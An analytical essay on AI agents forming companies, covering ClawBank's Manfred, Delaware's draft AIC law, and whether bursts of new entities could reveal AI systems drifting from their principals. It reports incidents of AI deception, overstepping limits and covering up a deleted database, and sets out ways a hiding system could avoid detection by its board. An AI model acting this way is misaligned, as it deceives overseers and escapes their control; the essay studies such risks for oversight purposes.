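On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company in Ohio. ClawBank believed Manfred was the first AI agent to do this on its own. A month later, a Delaware committee had a draft law for companies that AI agents would manage and humans or ordinary companies would own. These two cases show how much of the work an agent can do and which steps still require a human's name.

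### What ClawBank announced

The new company is Aineko LLC, according to JBizNews, which cites ClawBank's post on X. ClawBank said nobody had directly instructed Manfred to form it. The agent is named partly after Manfred Macx, a character in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*.

Nijkerk (2026), in *The Protocol*, a newsletter from the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk, adds that Manfred had obtained an Employer Identification Number (EIN), the tax number American businesses use, and had an insured US bank account and a crypto wallet. Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, told CoinDesk that Manfred could already exchange more than 30 cryptocurrencies for money in its bank account. Manfred was built to trade cryptocurrency, but that feature was not yet ready.

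According to Claw Times (2026), a site about AI agents, Manfred filled in the EIN application on the IRS website, received the number within seconds, opened the bank account and created the wallet. But JBizNews notes that Manfred had mentioned a bank account in a manifesto before the Ohio registration. If that account existed at the time, it must have belonged to a person or another company, because Aineko LLC had not yet been formed.

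Most of this comes from ClawBank, which had a service to promote. The post announcing Aineko LLC also said that other agents could now use ClawBank to form American companies.

### The human on the forms

Accounts conflict on what role the human played. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) reports that no human signed the founding documents or typed answers into the IRS website. According to Claw Times, an agent may form a company if a human co-signs at the start, but the LLC belongs to the agent. The blog Rentier Digital reports that Conder signed as the LLC's legal guarantor and would be liable for its debts.

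The official rules make some of these accounts more plausible than others. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Articles of organization* (2021), one or more "persons" must sign the document that creates an LLC. A statutory agent, who receives official papers for the company, must also sign. A company can legally count as a person, but software normally does not.

The Ohio filing must name the LLC and its statutory agent but need not name an owner, so it may not show whether Aineko LLC belongs to Conder, to another company or, as Claw Times says, to the AI agent. The filing doesn't require a guarantor either. If Conder did promise to cover the LLC's debts, he probably did so in a separate contract, because the owner of an LLC is not normally liable for them.

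The tax number (EIN) is better evidence that a human took part. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* explains that every application must name a responsible party, someone who controls the company and directly or indirectly manages its money. Unless the applicant is a government body, the responsible party must be a human with a personal taxpayer number. The IRS (2019) introduced the rule to stop companies from using their own EINs to obtain more.

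Manfred could have filled in the application, but it required a human's name and number. These were probably Conder's, though outsiders cannot check because the IRS does not publish applications.

The rule also makes it hard to see how Aineko LLC could be what Conder calls a "zero-human company". The IRS does not accept a nominee with little or no control over the company's assets as the responsible party. Either a human controls Aineko LLC, in which case it has at least one human in charge, or nobody could properly have been its responsible party. The IRS issues the number for tax purposes, not as an official finding that an AI agent may own or run a company.

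Applying for tax numbers would also slow down an AI system setting up many companies. According to the IRS's *Get an employer identification number*, the online service is free and takes minutes, but it issues only one number per responsible party per day. Forty companies that named the same person would therefore need forty days to get their numbers. All forty could still appear in a company register on the first day, because founders register a company with the state before they apply for its tax number.

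ClawBank later announced that two of its incorporated agents had signed a contract with each other. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian* describes an agreement written both as ordinary legal text and as code that carries it out. The agents negotiated the price and deadline for a logo. Conder had told them to find another legal entity and buy or sell something, so the decision to trade was his. Since both agents were ClawBank's, the deal is weak evidence that an unrelated business would sign a contract with an AI agent.

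### A company for every agent

Meow, which provides business bank accounts, sells a similar service and is more open about what the human does. The customer pastes a prompt into a chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT and answers four questions about the company's type, state, name and beneficial owner. After an identity check, the LLC and its account are ready in about fifteen minutes, according to Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*.

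Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC* describes the identity check as the only step that requires a human. The agent can sign up by itself and fetch the emailed passcode from the customer's inbox. It then sends a link to the human owner, who enters a Social Security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie. Meow is describing a product it sells, but the check is consistent with the IRS rule.

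Meow recommends a separate LLC for each agent that handles money. Its reasons are bookkeeping, limited liability and damage control, which it considers the most important for agents that serve consumers. An attacker who takes over one agent can steal no more than the balance of that agent's LLC, provided the agent has no access to the parent company's reserves. An aircraft lessor that puts each aircraft in a separate company has much the same motive, so the advice makes business sense even though Meow profits when customers follow it.

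If many businesses followed it, the normal rate of company formation would rise. Suppose that Parent, in the imaginary group, usually forms two companies a year. It now gives each of 20 agents an LLC, and replaces all the agents and their LLCs every year. Parent would form 22 companies a year, 11 times its old rate, even though it has nothing to hide. Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* also offers the service to people working alone who want a new company for every project.

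The practice would also make a hidden company easier to overlook. Today, managers might ask about an LLC that nobody at Parent recognizes. If Parent had a new LLC for every agent, they might assume that an unfamiliar one belonged to an agent they had not heard of. Meow's identity check would record the name of a human who had approved the company, but that person could be a junior employee who approved twenty others that month.

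### Companies with no owner

An agent that fills in forms for a human owner raises few new legal questions. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern described a more radical arrangement, a company with no human in it. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member (owner). The LLC's operating agreement, the private contract that governs it, commits it to do whatever a particular piece of software decides. The person then withdraws. The LLC now has no members and the software makes its decisions, but it can still own property and sign contracts.

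Lawyers disagree about whether this would work. Many American states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, and an operating agreement may not always be able to override this. A cautious founder could avoid the problem by keeping a human or another company as a member in name only.

LoPucki built his 2018 warning on Bayern's idea. He argued that an algorithm could use a company's identity to trade and accumulate wealth while concealing that no human was in control. He also doubted that governments could prevent this, because states compete for company fees and a company can move to a more permissive jurisdiction.

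Officials and lawyers have since taken the possibility more seriously. In January 2026, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought that an AI agent probably could not form an LLC. In July, she and Nay, the founder of an AI company, argued for a new type of company for agents in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). The article cites an essay Nay co-wrote in 2023, which argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. That argument is compatible with Patibanda-Sanchez's January view, which was about forming a company rather than running one.

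### Delaware's draft law

The new type of company would be called an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. The June 2 draft of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would allow AICs only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which businesses can ask for exemptions from state rules.

Under the draft, an AI agent would manage the company but not own it, although Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, describes the proposal as giving the agent its own legal entity. Each AIC would have exactly one member. If that member died, dissolved or went bankrupt and nobody took its place, the AIC would have to dissolve, which rules out Bayern's arrangement.

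Under the general rules for AICs, the member can be an individual, but only a Delaware entity can apply to the sandbox. An entrepreneur would therefore need an ordinary Delaware company to own the AIC, so a single test would involve at least two legal entities. The member must also name a human representative.

The agent must keep a signed log of every action it takes. The member can read any record the AIC keeps, and the state official who runs the sandbox can demand to see those relevant to the test. The participant must keep these records for at least two years after the test. The records the participant gives the state are confidential, so the public would not see the log. The log also depends on the agent to record its own actions honestly.

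**Capital.** An AIC's assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum, which the secretary of state would set, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or similar assets. If the minimum were $100,000, an AIC with debts of $300,000 would need assets of more than $400,000, including at least $100,000 in cash or similar assets. The member must make up any shortfall, and creditors can enforce this duty.

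The member is otherwise protected from the AIC's debts as long as the AIC has enough capital. The member loses this protection if it uses the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it lets the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.

**Disclosure.** Before dealing with another party, the AIC must give the name of its sandbox participant, its registration number and the date the test will end. It must also say how to complain and that Delaware does not endorse it. Read literally, the draft lets AICs test their services only with other organizations, because its definition of a counterparty excludes individuals.

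**Suspension.** The official in charge can immediately suspend a test and order the AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the rules or harm to the public. The participant can appeal to the committee that oversees the sandbox, but not to a court. It must also swear that it has the technical ability to shut down its agent.

**Time limits.** The sandbox would last 30 months, and each participant would have up to 24 months to finish its test. A participant that registered after the first year would have at most 18 months. The law itself would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

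The draft also keeps some power with the member. Under the June text, only the member can sue in the AIC's name to enforce its rights, although the bill's principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that agents could file and defend lawsuits. The draft gives the member express duties of loyalty and care towards the AIC but gives the agent none, though general legal principles might fill this gap.

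### Questions about the proposal

Delaware has not adopted the AIC. In June, Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the sandbox subcommittee, said the General Assembly would not consider it until 2027, so the text may change.

Its supporters argue that agents are already doing business and that nobody is clearly accountable when something goes wrong. The committee's chair, Patrick Callahan, pointed out that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that without a lawful home in the United States, agents will move offshore or to anonymous networks.

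Both have a stake in the proposal. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework. Delaware already collects more than $2 billion a year from companies, about a third of its revenue, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax. Patibanda-Sanchez said that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". LoPucki was worried about this kind of incentive. The secretary of state would also chair the committee that admits applicants.

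The committee's members could not say which rules applicants might want to avoid. When a reporter asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz answered "fair enough", but he did not believe a company would try it. The draft offers some protection because the agency responsible for a rule can veto an exemption from it, and participants remain subject to criminal and consumer protection law.

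### Could an AIC form other companies?

The draft's only sentence on this subject bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC, but not from owning an ordinary company. An AIC may do anything "necessary or convenient" for its stated purpose, and Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can. If the purpose were broad enough, the agent could apparently form forty ordinary Delaware LLCs.

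Those LLCs would be harder to recognize than the AIC itself. An AIC must have "AIC" or its full form in its name, and its public certificate must name its member and state that an AI agent manages it. An LLC that the AIC owned would not have to meet these requirements. It also would not have to tell other parties about the test, unless the committee made this a condition.

The ban on one AIC owning another also has a gap. A Delaware LLC can be the member of an AIC, and the draft doesn't exclude LLCs owned by an AIC. An agent could therefore place an LLC between two AICs, although the second AIC would still need the committee's approval.

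The member might notice the new companies in the agent's log, which would record each formation if the agent followed the rules. If the agent left one out, the member would need outside records, such as bank statements, to find it. The legislature could make the companies easier to find by requiring an AIC to report every company it forms or acquires, and by extending the disclosure rules to those companies.

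### Registration as a way to identify AI agents

LoPucki feared that a company would help an AI system hide. Other proposals would use a company to identify the system and the people responsible for it.

An injured customer may have trouble establishing which AI system caused the harm. One agent can consist of several programs, perhaps based on different models, and its operator can copy or merge them. An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, would avoid part of this problem. Humans would own it, AI systems would run it, and its registration would connect the systems' actions to the owners. The customer could sue the A-corp without first working out which copy of which program made the decision.

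The details of the registration determine whether this works.

| What the public filing must show | Ohio LLC | Proposed Delaware AIC |
|---|---|---|
| The company's owner | No | Yes |
| The human behind a corporate owner | No | No |
| That an AI agent runs the company | No | Yes |
| The company's purpose | No | Yes |

An ordinary Ohio LLC could therefore serve the purpose LoPucki feared, since its filing need not identify the owner or the software in charge. A Delaware AIC would disclose that an agent was running it, but a member of the public who looked up the owner would find another company. The registered agent, who forwards legal papers to the human representative, would have that person's name, but the certificate would not include it.

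Digital credentials could connect agents to organizations without requiring a new company for each agent. GLEIF, the foundation behind the LEI, proposed credentials for AI agents in August 2026. A credential based on the LEI could let a supplier check which organization an agent represents before accepting its order. According to Rentier Digital, the identity company Indicio is developing a way for banks to authenticate agents that regulated institutions use.

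Such a credential would be only as informative as the record behind it. If an agent represented a shell company that had lawfully reported no parent, the supplier could confirm the shell's name but not who owned it. The credential also wouldn't show whether the organization's board knew what the agent was buying. Credentials would be more useful to the board if the organization kept a central list of every one it had issued, because the board could then ask what each agent was for.

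A bill from some Ohio legislators would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as officers, directors or managers of companies, according to the Ohio Legislature's analysis. The bill would void any such appointment and attribute an AI system's assets to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Rentier Digital reported after Manfred's announcement that the bill had not become law.

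The Ohio bill would prevent Aineko LLC from formally appointing Manfred as its manager, but stopping a human manager from approving whatever Manfred recommended would be much harder. In that case, the public record would show only the human. Delaware's approach at least gives honest operators a way to disclose that an AI agent is in charge. An AI system that wanted to hide a company from its principals could persuade somebody to put their name on an ordinary LLC, so it would have little reason to apply for an AIC, which comes with a log, inspections and an owner who can read everything.

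## Would a burst of new entities reveal an AI-run organization?

An AI system that hid its assets in ordinary LLCs might still reveal itself by forming too many at once. However, the structures in the table offer little support for the claim that a rapid, unexplained rise in new entities would be an early sign that the systems running an organization had drifted from their principals' goals. No such rise exposed what people were hiding in any of these structures.

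| Structure | Who built it | Hidden from whom | Number of entities | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's and Oracle's subsidiaries | Managers | The public | Fell on the lists, though most still existed | Searches of company registers |
| FTSE 100 subsidiaries | Managers | The public, perhaps tax inspectors | Rose on the lists after a campaign | A charity's check of the filings |
| Mossack Fonseca's offshore companies | The firm, for its customers | The public and often the authorities | Active companies peaked in 2009 | A leak |
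| Formations House's companies | The firm, for its customers | The public and often the authorities | About 400,000 by its own count | A leak |
| Enron's Chewco, LJM and Raptors | The finance chief and colleagues | Shareholders and, in part, the board | A few over three years | Losses, press reports and a board inquiry |
| Lehman Brothers | Managers | Nobody on purpose | Thousands, with no known burst | Bankruptcy |
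| Ooki DAO | Its founders | Nobody, though members could be anonymous | No new entity on the register | The founders' own announcement |
| Aineko LLC | The agent Manfred, probably using a human's details | Nobody, as far as is known | Rose by one | ClawBank's own announcement |

The other cases concerned the records themselves, in which a new legal requirement or a changed spelling can produce growth that never happened.

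Enron is the closest match to the claim, since its managers kept important facts from the board. But they did most of the damage with a few entities, several of which the board had approved. Lehman's managers lost track of their own structure, though nobody had designed it to confuse them. The table includes no organization whose AI systems are known to have drifted, so the case for the claim has to depend on its premises.

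### Whether drifting systems would need companies

AI systems have sometimes hidden things from the people they work for. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The assistant then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss and wrongly said the deletion was irreversible.

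In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent had invented several online identities during a cybersecurity test. According to Check Point's *Three AI security disclosures, fourteen days*, the agent used them to pressure a real programmer to approve malicious code, but the programmer refused. Agents went beyond the test's limits in 10 of 122 runs.

These incidents make it plausible that a system would create many false or misleading records to get its way. But both agents used what they could already access. Database entries and online accounts are cheaper and quicker to create than companies, and nobody has to file financial statements for them.

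Requiring a human name on a company's papers may not stop an AI system from forming companies. In a test before OpenAI released GPT-4, the model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model made up an excuse.

A stronger objection is that an AI-run organization already has companies. In the imaginary group, the systems that run Parent's business could sign contracts and hold money in the names of Shops or Brands. They would need a new company only to hold assets that the board might otherwise find and take back.

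Some kinds of drift involve no such assets. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that learns to agree with its users because agreement earns high ratings. An organization that drifted this way could pursue the wrong target for years through its existing subsidiaries without any change in its entity count.

### Whether they would form many at once

LoPucki calculated that an algorithm with a company in each of ten jurisdictions is more likely to survive government bans than one with a company in a single jurisdiction, which gives it a reason to spread its assets. But extra companies can make it harder to hide from a board. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the board has a 5 percent chance each year of finding any given hidden company, and that finding one would lead it to the rest. A system with one hidden company has a 95 percent chance of going undetected for the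 year, while a system with forty has about a 13 percent chance (0.95⁴⁰) if the chances of discovery are independent.

A burst therefore makes more sense for a system trying to outlast governments than for one hiding from its principals. The system could reduce the risk by keeping the companies unconnected, with different agents, addresses and directors, but that would also make them harder for an outsider to recognize as a group. Identity checks and the daily limit on American tax numbers would also slow a system trying to form many companies at once.

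### Property companies and data centres

The claim also depends on bursts being rare among ordinary organizations, but in some industries they are routine. BREIT, a property trust managed by the investment firm Blackstone, had no revenue in 2016 and had 115 properties at the end of 2017. The figures in its *Exhibit 21.1* for the end of 2020 total about 1,009 subsidiaries under 47 holding companies, though it may count some twice. That is an average of nearly five more subsidiaries a week for four years.

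The exhibit lists the holding companies by name but gives only the number of subsidiaries below each one. BREIT Industrial Holdings LLC, for example, has "259 subsidiaries". An outsider can see that the trust grew very quickly but cannot look up the new companies one by one.

BREIT's board does not choose its buildings, which is one way the trust resembles an AI-run organization. According to BREIT's *Form 10-K* (2021), an adviser that is part of Blackstone finds, finances and sells the properties and supplies the executives, while the board oversees the adviser. The $24.1 billion the trust had raised from selling shares by March 2021 is an obvious explanation for the growth.

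Some owners publish enough for outsiders to work out what a company is for. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Real estate holding as at 31.12.18* lists the property companies of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, their locations and the fund's stake in each. One, T-C 501 Boylston Venture LLC, has a Boston street address in its name.

Small landlords also form companies in large numbers. Hamptons' *Record 66,587 buy-to-let companies set up in 2025* (2026) reports that landlords formed 8 percent more companies in 2025 than in 2024, with a peak of 6,493 in September. Only mail-order firms were a more common type of new business that year. The estate agency attributes the trend mainly to tax, beginning with the loss of full mortgage interest relief for higher-rate taxpayers who own rental property in their own names. These companies have many different owners, but a search for companies formed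 in the same month at the same address could easily flag an accountant with many landlord clients.

AI data centre companies create new entities because lenders want separate security for each loan. For example, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, listed 12 subsidiaries in its March 2026 annual report (CoreWeave, 2026). Five of them were called CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. and numbered II to VI. Number VII was not on the list, although its assets secured a loan that CoreWeave announced in July 2025. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes a further $2.6 billion loan in August 2026 through another entity.

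*CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines seven of the company's loan agreements and finds that the cash from each deal goes first to repay that deal's loan. CoreWeave has a numbered series of companies with nearly identical names because of how it borrows, although such a series may look like the work of a machine.

The number of entities may have little to do with the amount of money involved. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025) describes one special purpose entity for Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, with over $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity. That is more than BREIT had raised from shareholders for its thousand or so subsidiaries. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta owns 20 percent of the project and the investment firm Blue Owl owns the rest, which keeps the full debt off Meta's balance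 sheet.

Other data centre companies do exist to hide who is behind a project. Quartz (2026) describes two Delaware LLCs with the same manager that fronted for Arkansas projects later found to be Google's. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* links another Delaware LLC to Meta.

Data centre projects often involve secrecy agreements. The sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague found them in at least 25 of 31 projects, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes a farmer who refused to sign one. Five months later, local officials said at a public meeting that a developer was considering the county for a data centre.

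A resident searching the records for such a project might find a new LLC that nobody could explain, and eventually an AI company behind it. This closely resembles the warning sign in the claim. But the company's managers had presumably ordered the secrecy to hide the buyer from neighbours and competitors, and the company's principals could learn who the buyer was by asking.

### What a burst would tell an observer

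The value of the sign depends on how common drift and innocent bursts are. Nobody has measured either, so all the numbers in this calculation are invented.

Suppose AI systems have drifted in 100 of 100,000 corporate groups, and a burst of new entities appears in 60 percent of those 100 groups and 5 percent of the rest. An observer who flags every group with a burst will flag 60 groups with drifted AI systems and 4,995 others (0.05 × 99,900). Only about 1.2 percent of the flagged groups will have drifted AI systems (60/5,055).

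Now suppose the observer can ask the principals of each flagged group what the new entities are for. The principals cannot explain the entities in 80 percent of the drifted groups, which leaves 48, and in 1 percent of the others, which leaves about 50. About 49 percent of the remaining groups have drifted.

The principals' failure to account for the new entities is stronger evidence of drift than the burst itself. The burst multiplies the odds of drift by 12 (60/5), and the failure to explain it multiplies them by another 80 (80/1). If the same 80 and 1 percent applied to every group, with or without a burst, a failure to explain new entities would alone give a 7 percent probability of drift, approximately six times the probability from a burst alone.

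The results are sensitive to the assumptions. In the table, each row changes one of them.

| Change | Share drifted among groups with a burst | Share drifted when the principals cannot explain the burst |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 49% |
| Only 10 groups have drifted | 0.12% | 9% |
| 20% of ordinary groups have a burst | 0.3% | 19% |
| Principals cannot explain 10% of ordinary bursts | 1.2% | 9% |
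| Only 10% of drifted groups have a burst | 0.2% | 14% |

More ordinary groups would have bursts of new entities if businesses followed the advice to form an LLC for every AI agent. The assumption that principals can explain 99 percent of ordinary bursts is also optimistic. Boards forget why they formed companies, and the officials who took over Lehman struggled to confirm what some of its subsidiaries owned.

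An outsider usually sees only the burst, so almost every burst looks unexplained, whether a property fund or a drifting system caused it. If an outsider fails to explain 90 percent of bursts of each kind, that failure is not evidence of drift, because 54 drifted groups and about 4,496 others remain unexplained, and the share that has drifted is still 1.2 percent.

Even this assumes the outsider can see the burst. A company register may show forty new companies without connecting them to Parent, and Parent's own list may omit all of them.

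### How a system could avoid a burst

The assumption that 60 percent of drifted groups would have a burst is generous, because a system trying to hide could easily avoid one. It could use very few companies, as Enron's managers did with Chewco, or form them slowly. If Parent normally forms two companies a year, a third company would hardly stand out, and one extra would be even harder to notice in a month when Parent forms forty to hold aircraft. The system could also buy dormant companies from an agent and form no new ones.

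A system may not need a subsidiary either. It could pay a friendly supplier in advance for computing power, or arrange for an independent company to hold an asset and follow its instructions. Under accounting rules, a company controlled by contract can count as a subsidiary, but only someone who knows about the contract can apply those rules. Money in a crypto wallet would not appear on a company register.

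If the system did form companies, it could keep them too small to need listing in Exhibit 21 and out of the regulated activities that require an LEI.

All these methods carry risks. A friendly supplier might keep the money, and a bank might question a dormant company that suddenly becomes active. But the systems best at hiding from their principals would probably also be the best at avoiding a well-known warning sign, so a burst of new entities is more likely to reveal a system that is careless or not trying to hide.

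### What warning frameworks look for

Researchers who study loss of control, when humans can no longer constrain or correct an AI system, mostly look for signs in the system's behaviour. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists deception among the warning signs researchers have already identified.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, propose seven indicators:

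- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorized resource acquisition
- goal misgeneralization (competently pursuing a goal that the designers did not intend)
- model and behaviour drift

Forming companies is not one of the seven indicators. If an AI system did it without permission, it could count as unauthorized resource acquisition, which covers attempts to obtain outside resources beyond authorized limits. The examples given for that indicator are gaining access to restricted software, obtaining higher permissions, recruiting people through manipulation, and copying data out of the organization.

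The Institute for Security and Technology has since applied its indicators to real incidents. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which Anthropic's model Claude had been told it had no internet access. Claude came across real computer systems and treated them as part of the exercise. The institute calls this a clear case of unauthorized resource acquisition, though Claude acquired access to computers rather than a company.

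According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, an operator can detect this kind of behaviour from signs such as unexpected network connections and unusual permission requests. These signs would often appear before anything reached a company register. An AI system that formed an LLC online would have to connect to a filing website or contact an agent, and somebody would have to pay the fee. The organization could see this in its own logs and bank statements, unless the system had altered them.

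Their warning scale also allows the level to rise to "high" when the same system shows two or more indicators. Entity formation could likewise be useful in combination with other signs. Forty new LLCs mean little by themselves, but they would deserve urgent attention if logs also showed that the system had lied about what it was doing.

### Whether a weak sign justifies an inquiry

A sign can be worth following up even if it is wrong almost 99 percent of the time, as long as checking is easy and missing a case would be very harmful. In the invented example, an investigator who picked groups at random would check an average of 1,000 to find one that had drifted. Checking only groups with a burst would reduce that to about 84.

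If each inquiry cost $500, also an invented figure, questioning all 5,055 flagged groups would cost about $2.5 million. The inquiries would identify 48 drifted groups at roughly $53,000 each, plus the cost of looking more closely at the 50 or so ordinary groups that also could not explain their new companies. A government worried about serious harm might think that worth paying. The inquiries would still miss 52 of the 100 drifted groups, 40 because they had no burst and 12 because their principals believed they could account for the new companies.

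This argument supports asking a group about a burst of new entities, but not freezing its bank accounts or publicly accusing it, since nearly every group with a burst would be innocent. Asking works better for a regulator than for a journalist or researcher, whose letters a private company can ignore.

A board can ask about new entities in its own group without waiting for a burst. With an internal register of entities, it could require an explanation for every new company, even in a year when few are formed, and check the explanations against records that the AI systems do not control.
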